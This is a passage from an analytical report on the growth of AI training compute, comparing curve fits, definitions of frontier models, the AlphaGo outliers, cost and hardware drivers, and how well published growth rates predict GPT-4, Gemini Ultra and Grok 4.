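| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 | 3.24 | 24% | 0.077 |
| Kinked | 1358.1 | 3.27 | 42% | 0.011 |
| Discontinuity | 1361.3 | 3.28 | 46% | 0.008 |

The simple exponential, growing at 4.1x a year (3.7x to 4.6x), has the lowest BIC. Its lead over the kinked curve depends on the strict count of three extra parameters for the kinked curve. With two, the kinked curve would score 1352.3, and the two would be practically tied. Cross-validation doesn't distinguish the curves either, since their errors differ by about 1%.

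Judged by their p-values, however, both breaks are significant at the usual 5% level. The p-values estimate how often chance alone would improve the fit this much if the simple exponential were correct. The results differ from BIC's because BIC's threshold rises with sample size. On the chi-squared test's scale, the kink improves the fit by 11.2 points. For three extra parameters, the threshold is 7.8 points for the test and 17.4 for BIC with 333 systems.

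The lower bar is suspect because the chi-squared calculation assumes that the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data, but Epoch AI picked the best of many dates. If, for example, trying all the dates is equivalent to ten independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. The surplus parameter in Epoch AI's count offsets some of this, but it's hard to say how much. A better test would generate thousands of artificial datasets with no break, search each for its best break date, and count how often the fit improved as much as it did in the real data.

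The bootstrap percentages probably also exaggerate the case for a break. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the systems and repeats others, and BIC counts the repeats as independent observations, which favors the flexible curves.

If there was a break, the data barely constrain it. The best kink is an acceleration in December 2018, to 5.6x a year, but its date could be anywhere from November 2013 to October 2023. The interval for the new growth rate runs from 3.9x to 107,494x a year. That absurd upper limit presumably comes from samples in which the break falls so late that only about ten systems follow it. (Epoch AI's tables call these 90% intervals, but the text introducing them says 80%.)

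Epoch AI doesn't rule out an acceleration. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, it found growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. This interval is so wide that the rate could have halved or doubled undetected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the interval and adds that estimates for the largest recent training runs are mostly uncertain and informal.

None of the four curves describes a split into two groups of systems. If a second group had appeared above the first, the spread around the trend would have widened, and a single curve with a bend or jump is a poor way to detect that.

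### The largest models: a slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI also fitted the curves to frontier models, both with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

| Curve | BIC, with both AlphaGo programs | Latest growth rate | BIC, without them | Latest growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 239.3 | 5.3x | 222.4 | 5.3x |
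| Kinked | 201.4 | 3.3x | 201.5 | 4.2x |
| Discontinuity | 195.1 | 4.4x | 203.2 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | – | 261.6 | – |

BIC scores can't be compared between the columns, because the columns cover different systems. Within each column, both curves with a break beat the simple exponential by about 20 to 44 points, and they beat it in every bootstrap sample. Epoch AI prefers the kinked curve fitted without the AlphaGo programs. In that curve, growth slows to 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x) in January 2018, though the break could lie anywhere between October 2016 and August 2019.

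A break is easier to detect among frontier models because they lie closer to their trend. The cross-validated errors imply that these models typically fall about 0.7 to 0.9 orders of magnitude from the simple exponential, compared with 1.8 for notable models in general.

The evidence is weaker than the BIC scores suggest, though. Without the AlphaGo programs, those scores imply that the kink reduces the squared error on the fitted systems by about 30% compared with a straight line. In cross-validation, which measures the error on systems left out of the fit, the reduction is only 4%, from 0.53 to 0.51, and with a discontinuity the error rises slightly, to 0.54.

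Hyperbolic growth scored nearly 40 points worse than the simple exponential, which looks odd. A hyperbola whose end date lies far in the future is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it should never score much more than about 4.5 points worse, the penalty for its extra parameter. The larger gap suggests that the fitting procedure never reached the nearly straight versions. The score therefore overstates the case against hyperbolic growth, although an upward-bending curve would not suit these data, which bend downwards.

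This break doesn't match the split that Sevilla and colleagues proposed. It comes more than two years after the first AlphaGo and marks a slowdown in growth, whereas a new class of very large systems would have made the top of the field jump upwards in late 2015. The discontinuity model could have placed its break in late 2015, but with the AlphaGo programs included, the interval for the break date is December 2016 to April 2019. Without them, it widens to September 2014 to June 2020, which includes late 2015. Epoch AI also allowed only one break per curve, so it didn't test for a jump in 2015 followed by a slowdown in 2018.

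### What counts as the frontier

The answer depends partly on which systems an analyst calls the largest. Four definitions have given four different pictures.

| Definition | Growth per year | Break |
|---|---|---|
| New records (2022 paper) | 3.2x in 2009–2016; 2.7x in 2016–2022, or 3.0x without the two AlphaGo programs | Upward jump about September 2015 |
| At least 10% of the previous record (Lohn, 2023) | Not stated | Slowdown |
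| Ten largest at release (Epoch AI, 2024) | 5.3x in 2010–2024; 4.2x after 2018 | Slowdown about 2018 |
| Far above average for their time (2022 rule, 2024 data) | 3.7x in 2010–2024 | No test published |

Sevilla and colleagues supported their third era with data on record-setting models. Their fitted line for records from 2009–2016 ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the next line starts at 10^21 even without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, a jump of more than 300-fold. But they had only seven to nine records per period, and the jump does not appear in newer data. In Epoch AI's current table, the first AlphaGo used only 1.3 times as much compute as the previous record holder, SNM-skip. The largest step between successive records since the start of 2014 is about eightfold, from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 in 2023.

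*Scaling AI* (Lohn 2023) used a broader group, every model with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. A kinked line with a slowdown had a BIC 32 points better than a straight line. An endnote also gives a result from the Akaike Information Criterion, which adds a penalty of two points per parameter regardless of sample size. Lohn describes this result as a one in fifty million chance that the straight line is better. The two scores imply a sample of only about 40 models if he counted two extra parameters. The odds don't account for the search for the break date, so they greatly overstate the evidence for the kinked line, but it would stay ahead even after a large correction. Lohn's text doesn't date the slowdown; "around 2017" is Epoch AI's description.

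His definition is very sensitive to outliers. OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero would have set the threshold at 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP from October 2017. Apart from DeepMind's board-game programs, no system in Epoch AI's table would have reached it until Megatron-BERT, an Nvidia language model, in September 2019. The definition would have excluded GPT-2, XLNet and RoBERTa, three of the best-known language models of those years. A running top ten is less sensitive because an outlier takes up only one of the ten places.

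Epoch AI tested whether its results depended on defining frontier models as the top ten. For every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty, the training compute of frontier models grew by between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, and the model with a discontinuity outperformed the simple exponential in every bootstrap sample.

All these cut-offs share a weakness that this check doesn't cover. Epoch AI's table lists only ten systems for 2010 and 2011 together, and all ten would count as frontier models unless Epoch AI ranked them against older systems. The table has about 60 systems for 2021 alone, so the top ten was much more selective by then. If a group starts as the whole field and ends as its top fraction, its compute will grow faster than the field's, especially at the start. Some of the slowdown could therefore come from the way the ranking begins.

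Lohn thought that compute might be growing more smoothly across all models than among the most compute-intensive ones, but considered this hard to test without a representative dataset. Epoch AI's results five months later fit that suggestion, though its dataset isn't representative either.

### Keeping or dropping the AlphaGo programs

Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero hardly affects the average growth of frontier models, which stays at 5.3x a year. But it changes which curve with a break scores best, and in the kinked fit it raises the latest growth rate from 3.3x to 4.2x a year. Over five years, growth of 3.3x a year multiplies compute by about 390, and 4.2x by about 1,300.

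Epoch AI slightly overstates this contrast. It describes the slowdown to 3.3x per year as the best fit when the AlphaGo programs are included, but in its own table the discontinuity scores better, with growth of 4.4x per year after the break. Across the four fits with a break, the latest rate ranges from 3.3x to 4.8x per year. Epoch AI's tentative summary of "4x/year" is a fair reading of that range.

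The best argument for dropping the two programs is that a forecast for the whole field shouldn't depend so much on one laboratory's Go programs, particularly when estimates of their compute differ by a factor of hundreds. The argument against dropping them is that Epoch AI's reason, the compute used to simulate games, is hard to apply consistently. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also learned by playing games, and Epoch AI doesn't mention dropping them. Language models now also learn partly from text they generate themselves.

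Epoch AI's newer, much lower estimates may have made it unimportant whether the fit includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. With those estimates, AlphaGo Zero would have ranked fifth among the systems published up to its release, and AlphaGo Master tenth. Neither would be an outlier, and a fit that included them should look much like the one that leaves out the old values. But if the new estimates are lower because they omit the simulated games, Epoch AI is still excluding that compute, only now through the estimates instead of the choice of systems.

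### Language models and single companies

Training compute for notable language models grew much faster than for the field as a whole, rising 9.5x a year (7.4x to 12.2x) from June 2017, when the Transformer appeared, to May 2024. The simple exponential had the lowest BIC by more than 10 points. Epoch AI started in June 2017 partly because it had only 21 estimates for earlier language models.

Epoch AI found that growth in training compute among the ten largest language models at any time slowed in about June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021). The kinked curve scored 136.3 and the discontinuous curve 135.7, compared with 151.2 for the simple exponential (lower is better). Each scored better than the simple exponential in 98% of bootstrap samples. The kink also reduced the cross-validated error by 18%, so this break has better support outside the fitted data than the break in the frontier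 as a whole. Estimated growth after the break was 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x) with the kinked curve and 6.7x with the discontinuous one.

Epoch AI's explanation is that language models were catching up. They started well below the largest systems, grew quickly as the field took an interest in them, and slowed once they reached the frontier at about the time of GPT-3. OpenAI's main models follow this pattern closely:

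| Step | Increase in training compute | Days between releases | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106x | 258 | about 700x |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163x | 469 | 53x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 1,021 | 4.5x |

GPT-1 used about 1/370 as much compute as GNMT, which had been the largest system in Epoch AI's current table until a month earlier. GPT-3 used more than any earlier system in that table. With no gap left to close, no developer could have kept increasing its training compute 53x a year. The lengthening intervals between GPT releases, which Lohn cited as a sign of slowing growth at the frontier, are better evidence that OpenAI had reached it.

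But GNMT was itself a language system, as were the earlier record holders Seq2Seq and SNM-skip. Starting in June 2017 leaves out all three. The low baseline belonged to the new kind of model that followed the Transformer, not to language systems as a whole. If Epoch AI also ranked only models published since June 2017, its first ten "top" language models would include several that used less than 10^17 FLOP, which would exaggerate the early growth. The estimate for the years after 2020 would be much less affected.

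The top models of individual companies grew at similar rates:

| Company | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind, including Google's other AI groups | From July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
| Meta | From July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

For each company, Epoch AI counted the models that had been among that company's ten largest releases. It left out Anthropic, which was newer and had released too few models. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, since the same companies built many of the frontier models, but they make it less likely that the overall rate comes only from new companies entering the field.

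Epoch AI also looked for a recent acceleration at Google, because Gemini Ultra was so large. Both curves with a break beat the simple exponential on BIC, by 26 and 34 points, but both did worse in cross-validation, and whether growth appeared to speed up or slow down depended on the details of the fit. Epoch AI therefore kept the simple exponential. It accepted the break for frontier models, where the kinked curve had only a 4% advantage in cross-validation. If it had put as much weight on cross-validation there, it would have had to describe the 2018 slowdown more cautiously.

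### Data from 2025 and 2026

More recent publications mostly fit one line without testing for breaks. Epoch AI's later fit to 428 notable models published up to September 2025 uses a simple exponential and cites the 2024 comparison as justification. Its dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a single rate of 5x a year (90% interval: 4x to 6x) for the five largest language models since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise gives about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models. None of the ten analyses posted in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* between September and November 2026 repeats the 2024 comparison.

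*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fitted a single trend line to twelve frontier models, from AlexNet to estimated training runs of 2026, and found that training compute grew 3.5x a year. By its own figures, compute grew about 4.8x a year between the first and last of these models. A gap this large means the fitted rate depends heavily on which models the researchers chose in between.

Epoch AI's current table allows a rough check of the 2018 slowdown on newer data. The figures below are for the tenth-largest system published up to each date, a measure that one extreme system can't move far. They start in 2013 to avoid the earlier years, when nearly every system counted as frontier.

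| Date | Tenth-largest system so far (FLOP) | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 1.3 × 10^17 | – |
| End of 2015 | 7.0 × 10^18 | 7.3x |
| End of 2017 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 7.0x |
| End of 2019 | 9.0 × 10^21 | 5.1x |
| End of 2021 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.5x |
| End of 2023 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 5.0x |
| September 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 4.2x |

Growth averaged 6.4x a year from the end of 2013 to the end of 2019, and 4.2x a year from then to September 2025. No AlphaGo program was among the ten largest at any of those three dates, so the slowdown doesn't depend on those programs, but its timing does. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the figure for 2017 would fall to 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, growth over the next two years would rise to 9x a year, and the slowdown would seem to begin around 2020.

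Two biases affect this comparison in opposite directions. The number of systems in the table rises from ten for 2013 to about 60 for 2021, which raises the compute of the tenth-largest system and hides some of the slowdown. Missing estimates for recent commercial models, including GPT-5, lower the 2025 figure and exaggerate the slowdown.

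## Evidence on causes: chips, parallel training and spending

A date that curve fitting suggests for a break in growth is more convincing if something outside the compute data changed at about the same time. Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip, training time and utilisation, and different causes of growth should leave different patterns. A switch to a better kind of chip is a one-off gain, so it should make compute jump. Methods that let developers add more chips every year should raise the growth rate until they reach some limit. Spending that only a few developers can afford could split the field into two groups.

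### The four factors since 2018

Epoch AI measured each factor separately for models released from 2018 onwards that ranked among the ten largest at the time. The intervals below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 bootstrap samples.

| Factor | Growth per year | Interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | about 33% |
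| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | about 27% |

Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms. For chips, this is 0.228 / (0.228 + 0.185 + 0.149), or about 0.4.

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since many models lack a figure for at least one factor. That seems right, because the models with all three figures give 4.3x. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which it knew for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation rose by about 1.1x a year, enough to account for 7% of the growth in compute.

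The results barely change if the group is the top five or top fifteen instead of the top ten, although chips account for 48% of growth in the top five. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4x to 1.6x a year. One generation of hardware may explain this. According to specifications in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's V100 was 6.6 times as fast as the P100 of 2016, while the A100 of 2020 was only 2.5 times as fast as the V100.

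No one has published a similar breakdown for the years before 2018, when all the proposed eras began, but two systems in OpenAI's 2018 post allow a rough comparison. Between AlexNet in 2012 and Neural Architecture Search about four years later, compute rose 5,300-fold by OpenAI's chip-and-time estimates. The number of GPUs rose from 2 to 800 and the training time from 5.5 days to 28, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for faster chips. More chips therefore account for 70% of the growth, compared with 40% since 2018. Neural Architecture Search was unusually easy to spread over many chips, so 70% is probably too high for the field. But the number of chips also contributed much more than training time to the compute used for Google's translation system, which was trained on 96 GPUs for nine days.

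### Around 2010: GPUs and very cheap experiments

Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as hardware improved. If the early compute estimates are right, spending on a typical training run must have stayed fairly flat. This is only an inference, because the dollar-cost studies start in 2009.

Better hardware explains only a small part of the growth in training compute after 2010. In its 2023 report on training costs, Epoch AI used a trend from 470 GPUs in which speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or grew by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Training compute was growing by 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so spending had to make up most of the difference. For 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the final training run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56),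 or about 3.1x.

At least in the early years, though, the growth in spending did not come from ever larger grants. Epoch AI's trend line for training cost rises from two cents in June 2009 to only about $20 in mid-2015. These figures cover only the wear on the hardware during the final run, assuming that developers replace a GPU after two years of use. On that assumption, training AlexNet on two cards for five and a half days used up 1.5% of the price of one card. Researchers could do ten or a hundred times as much training without a new source of money.

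GPUs alone also cannot explain twelve years of faster growth, because a laboratory switches from ordinary processors to GPUs only once. Even if the switch made training a hundred times faster, it would account for only two of the nearly eight orders of magnitude that the trend line gained between 2010 and 2022. If laboratories switched at different times, average training compute would climb for several years and then level off.

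Epoch AI's 2024 article offers an explanation that fits these costs better. It proposes that until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware researchers could have used, a gap it calls a "compute overhang". Once developers saw that deep learning improved with scale, they caught up by using small but rapidly growing groups of GPUs. On this view, GPUs mattered in 2010 because they helped produce the results that made scaling look worthwhile. Epoch AI says it is not confident in the explanation, and nobody has tested it against the early data.

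### 2015-2016: parallel training and company money

The methods that OpenAI credited for its last era, such as huge batches and architecture search, let one project use hundreds of chips. They explain well why training compute grew quickly for the largest systems after 2015, but they explain poorly why systems split into two groups. Any laboratory could read the papers and use the methods, yet Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for regular-scale systems kept growing at the old rate. The methods can account for the split only if some developers could not pay for the chips.

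Sevilla and colleagues added this and cited three outside cost estimates to support it. Epoch AI's current estimates for the same systems are much lower.

| System | Cost cited in the 2022 paper | Epoch AI's current estimate (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | $35 million | $600,000 |
| AlphaStar (2019) | $12 million | $100,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4.6 million | $2 million |

The costs in the middle column fall over time, which fits an exceptional project in 2017 better than a lasting move to bigger budgets. Sevilla and colleagues called these figures rough. They doubted that they could tell a new category from a continued trend, and they left open whether AlphaGo was unique.

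The newer figures, from Epoch AI's table of project costs, count only the value that each project's hardware lost during the run. This method can't explain the whole difference, because Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud rental prices are only about twice as high on average. They also found that estimates for models trained on Google's TPUs could be off by a factor of five, but even then AlphaGo Zero would have cost no more than $3 million.

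The same table helps explain why Epoch AI's compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero is now so far below OpenAI's. The table's other five systems from 2016 and 2017 cost $9 to $43 per 10^18 FLOP, while AlphaGo Zero cost about $920 and AlphaGo Master about $1,470. The simplest explanation is that the dollar figures include the chips that played the simulated games, but the FLOP figures exclude the computation those chips did.

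If so, cost is the better guide to how unusual these programs were. AlphaGo Zero cost three times as much as Google's translation system GNMT, the most expensive of the other five, and no system in the table cost more until OpenAI Five in December 2019. Cost does set the AlphaGo programs apart from other systems of their time, but they are two programs from one laboratory, and a threefold gap is far smaller than the two orders of magnitude that the split is supposed to involve.

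*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the share of AI supercomputing performance held by governments and academia has shrunk, which suggests that companies became more important. This is consistent with company spending as a cause, but it doesn't link that spending to 2015 specifically.

### Does spending have a break of its own?

In 2023, Epoch AI found slower cost growth for 25 large-scale systems, at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (90% interval 0.1 to 0.4), or about 1.6x. This isn't separate evidence of a bend or gap in compute, because the main method divides each system's compute by a smooth trend in GPU prices, so any bend or gap in compute reappears in the costs. A second method used the prices of the actual Nvidia GPUs and also gave 0.2, but with only six large-scale systems.

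The report points out that the slow growth in the cost of large-scale systems could not have lasted. The fitted lines end in mid-2022 at about $1 million for large-scale systems and $80,000 for all systems. If the difference between the two growth rates had persisted, the average system would have cost as much as the large-scale ones by early 2026. The report attributes most of the slow growth to how the large-scale group was chosen, which gives a lot of weight to the early AlphaGo outliers.

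Cottier and colleagues avoided that selection rule in 2024, when they estimated the cost of hardware depreciation and energy for training 41 frontier models. Costs grew by 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x; the current version gives a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Using cloud prices instead gives nearly the same rate, 2.5x. Leaving out models trained on TPUs, whose prices Google doesn't publish, raises the growth rate to about 3x, so the uncertainty about TPUs affects the estimate more than the choice of method does.

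They also tried selecting models by their distance from the compute trend, which is close to what the large-scale rule does. This produced a flatter cost trend than the other selection methods because it imposes an "artificially flat floor" and excludes many earlier models. This probably explains a large part of the difference between 1.6x and 2.4x.

The 2024 study can't confirm that an era began in 2015, however. Cottier and colleagues started their data on 1 October 2015 because Sevilla and colleagues had dated the large-scale era from then. Their sample includes no earlier systems, so it can't show whether growth changed at that date. They fitted a single line to the costs and didn't report testing for a break within the period.

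Epoch AI's project costs suggest breaks on other dates. If game-playing programs are excluded, the record cost in the table was about $200,000 in September 2016, and no system cost noticeably more until GPT-3, at $2 million, in May 2020. The record then rose slowly to $5 million for GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and jumped to $40 million for GPT-4 four months later. Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. If I had to date a change in spending from these figures, I would choose 2020 or 2023 over 2015, but record costs are as fragile a basis for dating a change as record FLOP. Most of these estimates could also be wrong by a factor of three or more.

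### Why growth slowed at the top

Sevilla and colleagues suggested four reasons why compute grew more slowly among large-scale systems between 2016 and 2022, and Epoch AI later added another, the end of the compute overhang. They did not test these explanations, but dates and costs give some indication of which are plausible.

The global chip shortage of 2020-22 came too late to cause the slowdown that Epoch AI found at the frontier, though it may have prolonged it. Epoch AI estimates that the slowdown began around 2018, with an interval that ends in August 2019. In 2021, GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price, and Nvidia reportedly struggled to supply its best chips. A tripling of prices would cut the compute a fixed budget buys by about half an order of magnitude, which is enough to notice.

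Very large training runs are also hard to engineer. Developers have to divide a model among many chips that exchange data constantly, and a mistake can be too expensive to correct. OpenAI discovered after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, and it couldn't afford to train the model again. If these difficulties slowed growth, the number of chips per run should have risen more slowly after 2018 than before. The comparison between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search suggests that it did, but two systems are too few to test the idea.

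The third suggestion is budget caps. Google's T5 project may have cost $10 million in cloud computing, a figure that covers more than the final training run. OpenAI had received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, but those credits also had to pay for OpenAI's experiments. Budget caps may have held back particular laboratories for a while, but they did not limit the industry as a whole, given what developers spent on GPT-4 and Grok 4 a few years later.

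The last of the four is that companies trained large models and never disclosed them. Outsiders have no way to check this.

Epoch AI offers a more specific explanation, proposing that growth slowed because runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. At a third of peak speed, completing 10^22 FLOP in a month would take about 600 P100s, enough to require a dedicated cluster, or fewer than 100 of the newer V100s. In Epoch AI's cost table, six systems published between September 2016 and October 2019 used between 6 × 10^21 and 9.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and none passed 10^22 until Nvidia's Megatron-BERT in September 2019. This looks like a barrier, although Epoch AI may have picked the threshold because it had seen the same systems. AlphaGo Zero would also have crossed it in 2017 by OpenAI's estimate. Once developers passed 10^22 FLOP, training compute grew quickly,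 and GPT-3 used 30 times that amount eight months after Megatron-BERT. This fits an obstacle that delayed the largest runs for a year or two better than one that slowed growth permanently.

The selection rule has better support than any of these as an explanation for the large-scale group's especially slow growth, because Cottier and colleagues compared it with alternatives. It doesn't explain the milder slowdown among the ten largest models.

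### Must growth fall to the pace of prices?

Soon after OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time, two researchers argued that this pace could not last because it depended on growth in spending. Compute is dollars spent multiplied by compute per dollar, so if spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as the price of compute falls.

Carey made this argument in 2018. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post of March 2019, summarises his finding that compute per dollar was doubling every 14 to 42 months, 4 to 12 times more slowly than compute in the largest projects. Spending therefore had to rise six- to ninefold a year to sustain the trend. The post concludes that even companies the size of Google and Amazon could keep this up for at most about two and a half more years, until the autumn of 2021.

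Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's chart was a reason to expect progress to slow down soon, though many readers had taken it as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. If compute had grown faster than people realised, he reasoned, each unit of it had contributed less to the progress they had seen, and the growth was less sustainable than they had assumed. He noted that people usually read fast-rising research spending in other fields, such as drug development, as bad news about future progress.

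*On AI and Compute* disputes the first half of Garfinkel's argument. It treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Learning that compute was higher than expected lowers the estimate of algorithm quality only if people already knew how capable the systems were. If they were unsure, they could instead conclude that the systems were more capable than they had seemed. Commenters on the post were not persuaded that compute was a better guide to the future than the progress researchers could observe directly. The second half of Garfinkel's argument, about sustainability, wasn't in dispute.

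Carey and Garfinkel were right that the 3.4-month doubling would end, but developers did not run out of money. Even starting from Epoch AI's low figure of $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero, sustaining that pace would have required spending between $800 million and $4 billion by late 2021. The most expensive system in Epoch AI's table at that point, Megatron-Turing NLG, cost $4 million, while Google's research and development budget was over $20 billion. Buying the hardware outright costs 10 to 100 times as much as the depreciation in these figures, but even then the largest projects cost much less than the biggest companies could afford.

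Training compute at the frontier is still growing faster than compute per dollar. Since 2018, compute has risen by about 4.2x a year and training costs by about 2.4x, which leaves roughly 1.75x a year for improvements in compute per dollar. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If budgets had stopped rising, compute would have doubled about every 15 months instead of about every six.

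*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer will cost $200 billion in 2030 if present trends continue. Training time may reach a limit before spending does. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't economically worthwhile, and that frontier language models will reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If training time then stopped increasing, and the number and speed of chips kept growing at their rates since 2018, training compute would grow about 2.4x a year, unless developers responded by adding chips faster.

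## How each description fares on later systems, 2020 to 2026

Extrapolated from 2020, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time implies far larger systems by 2025 than the 10.7-month doubling time of the large-scale group does. Systems released since 2020 can help decide between the two rates.

In its 2024 article, Epoch AI tested growth rates of 4x and 5x a year against later models. It started from GPT-3, which came out in late May 2020 and used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and projected the training compute of the largest model at the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, while 5x gives 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute these models actually used, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, lie between the two projections, and Gemini Ultra is closer to the 4x one.

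### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

The table below applies more growth rates to the same starting point and adds Grok 4. Apart from the four projections just given, the figures are this report's calculations, not Epoch AI's.

| Growth per year | Source of the rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5x | OpenAI, 2018 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^28 |
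| 6.9x | Epoch AI, frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 5x | Epoch AI, 2024, upper figure | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 4.4x | Sevilla and colleagues, all systems, 2010–2022 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 4x | Epoch AI, 2024, lower figure | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 3.2x | Epoch AI, notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^26 |
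| 2.3x | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale group | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| | **Estimated training compute** | **2 × 10^25** | **5 × 10^25** | **5 × 10^26** |

OpenAI's rate predicts 160 times too much training compute for Grok 4, and the large-scale rate predicts about 24 times too little. Epoch AI's least certain estimates could be off by that much, but for the large-scale rate to be right, the estimates for all three models would have to be too high, by factors of about 6, 9 and 24.

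The rates in the middle of the table are much harder to tell apart. After five years, projections at 4x and 5x a year differ by only a factor of three, and Grok 4 falls between them. Training compute grew 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

The 4.4x rate comes within about 20% of the training compute of all three models. Sevilla and colleagues published it in early 2022, before any of the models existed, as the rate for the whole field. They also fitted another rate to the large-scale group, but the whole-field rate predicted the largest models' compute far better. This counts against treating that group as a separate trend, at least for forecasting.

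The large-scale trend is no more accurate when projected from the trend line itself instead of from GPT-3. The line ended at 6 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022, and doubling every 10.7 months would have brought it to about 8 × 10^24 by June 2025. By then, Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, with about two a month appearing during 2024.

### How much of this is hindsight

Epoch AI fitted its 4-5x annual rate to data through May 2024. Because the data included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the rate should describe those models fairly well. To avoid this overlap, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data from before GPT-3's release. It found growth of 3.2x a year among notable models (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x among frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x).

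Epoch AI thought these rates were still reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, though much less certain. For GPT-4, the rates give a range of 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which contains the real figure but spans almost a factor of nine. By Grok 4, the range spans a factor of 50. A forecaster in June 2020 could have used this evidence to rule out OpenAI's rate, but not to identify 4x or 5x as the right one.

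Grok 4 is a fairer test of the 2024 recommendation because it appeared more than a year after Epoch AI's data ended. Starting from Gemini Ultra, growth of 4x a year gives 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, and 5x gives 6.5 × 10^26. Grok 4's estimated training compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is within that range. The test is still an easy one because the two models are only 19 months apart, and even the 2.3x rate would have underestimated Grok 4's compute by less than a factor of three.

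### Starting from AlphaGo Zero

The ranking of the rates depends on using GPT-3 as the starting point. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the record holder in October 2017 by OpenAI's estimate, gives a different ranking, and using Epoch AI's much lower current estimate of its training compute gives a third.

| Starting system | GPT-4 at 2.3x | GPT-4 at 4x | GPT-4 at 11.5x | Rate that reaches GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
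| GPT-3, 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 4.5x |
| AlphaGo Zero, 1.7 × 10^23 (OpenAI) | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^28 | 2.4x |
| AlphaGo Zero, 6.5 × 10^20 (Epoch AI now) | 6 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^26 | 6.8x |

With OpenAI's figure, the large-scale rate of 2.3x is almost exactly right for GPT-4, and the 4x rate gives an estimate 15 times too high. With Epoch AI's figure, the 4x rate gives an estimate 17 times too low. Three defensible calculations for GPT-4 therefore give rates of 2.4x, 4.5x and 6.8x.

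The results differ so much because the starting systems exceeded the compute of the rest of the field by different amounts. The 2022 paper's trend line for all systems since 2010 provides a common baseline. GPT-3 used about 60 times as much compute as the trend value for its date. With the line extended forward, GPT-4 used about 65 times the trend value, Gemini Ultra about 55 times and Grok 4 about 50 times. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 times the trend value by OpenAI's estimate, but only 6 times by Epoch AI's.

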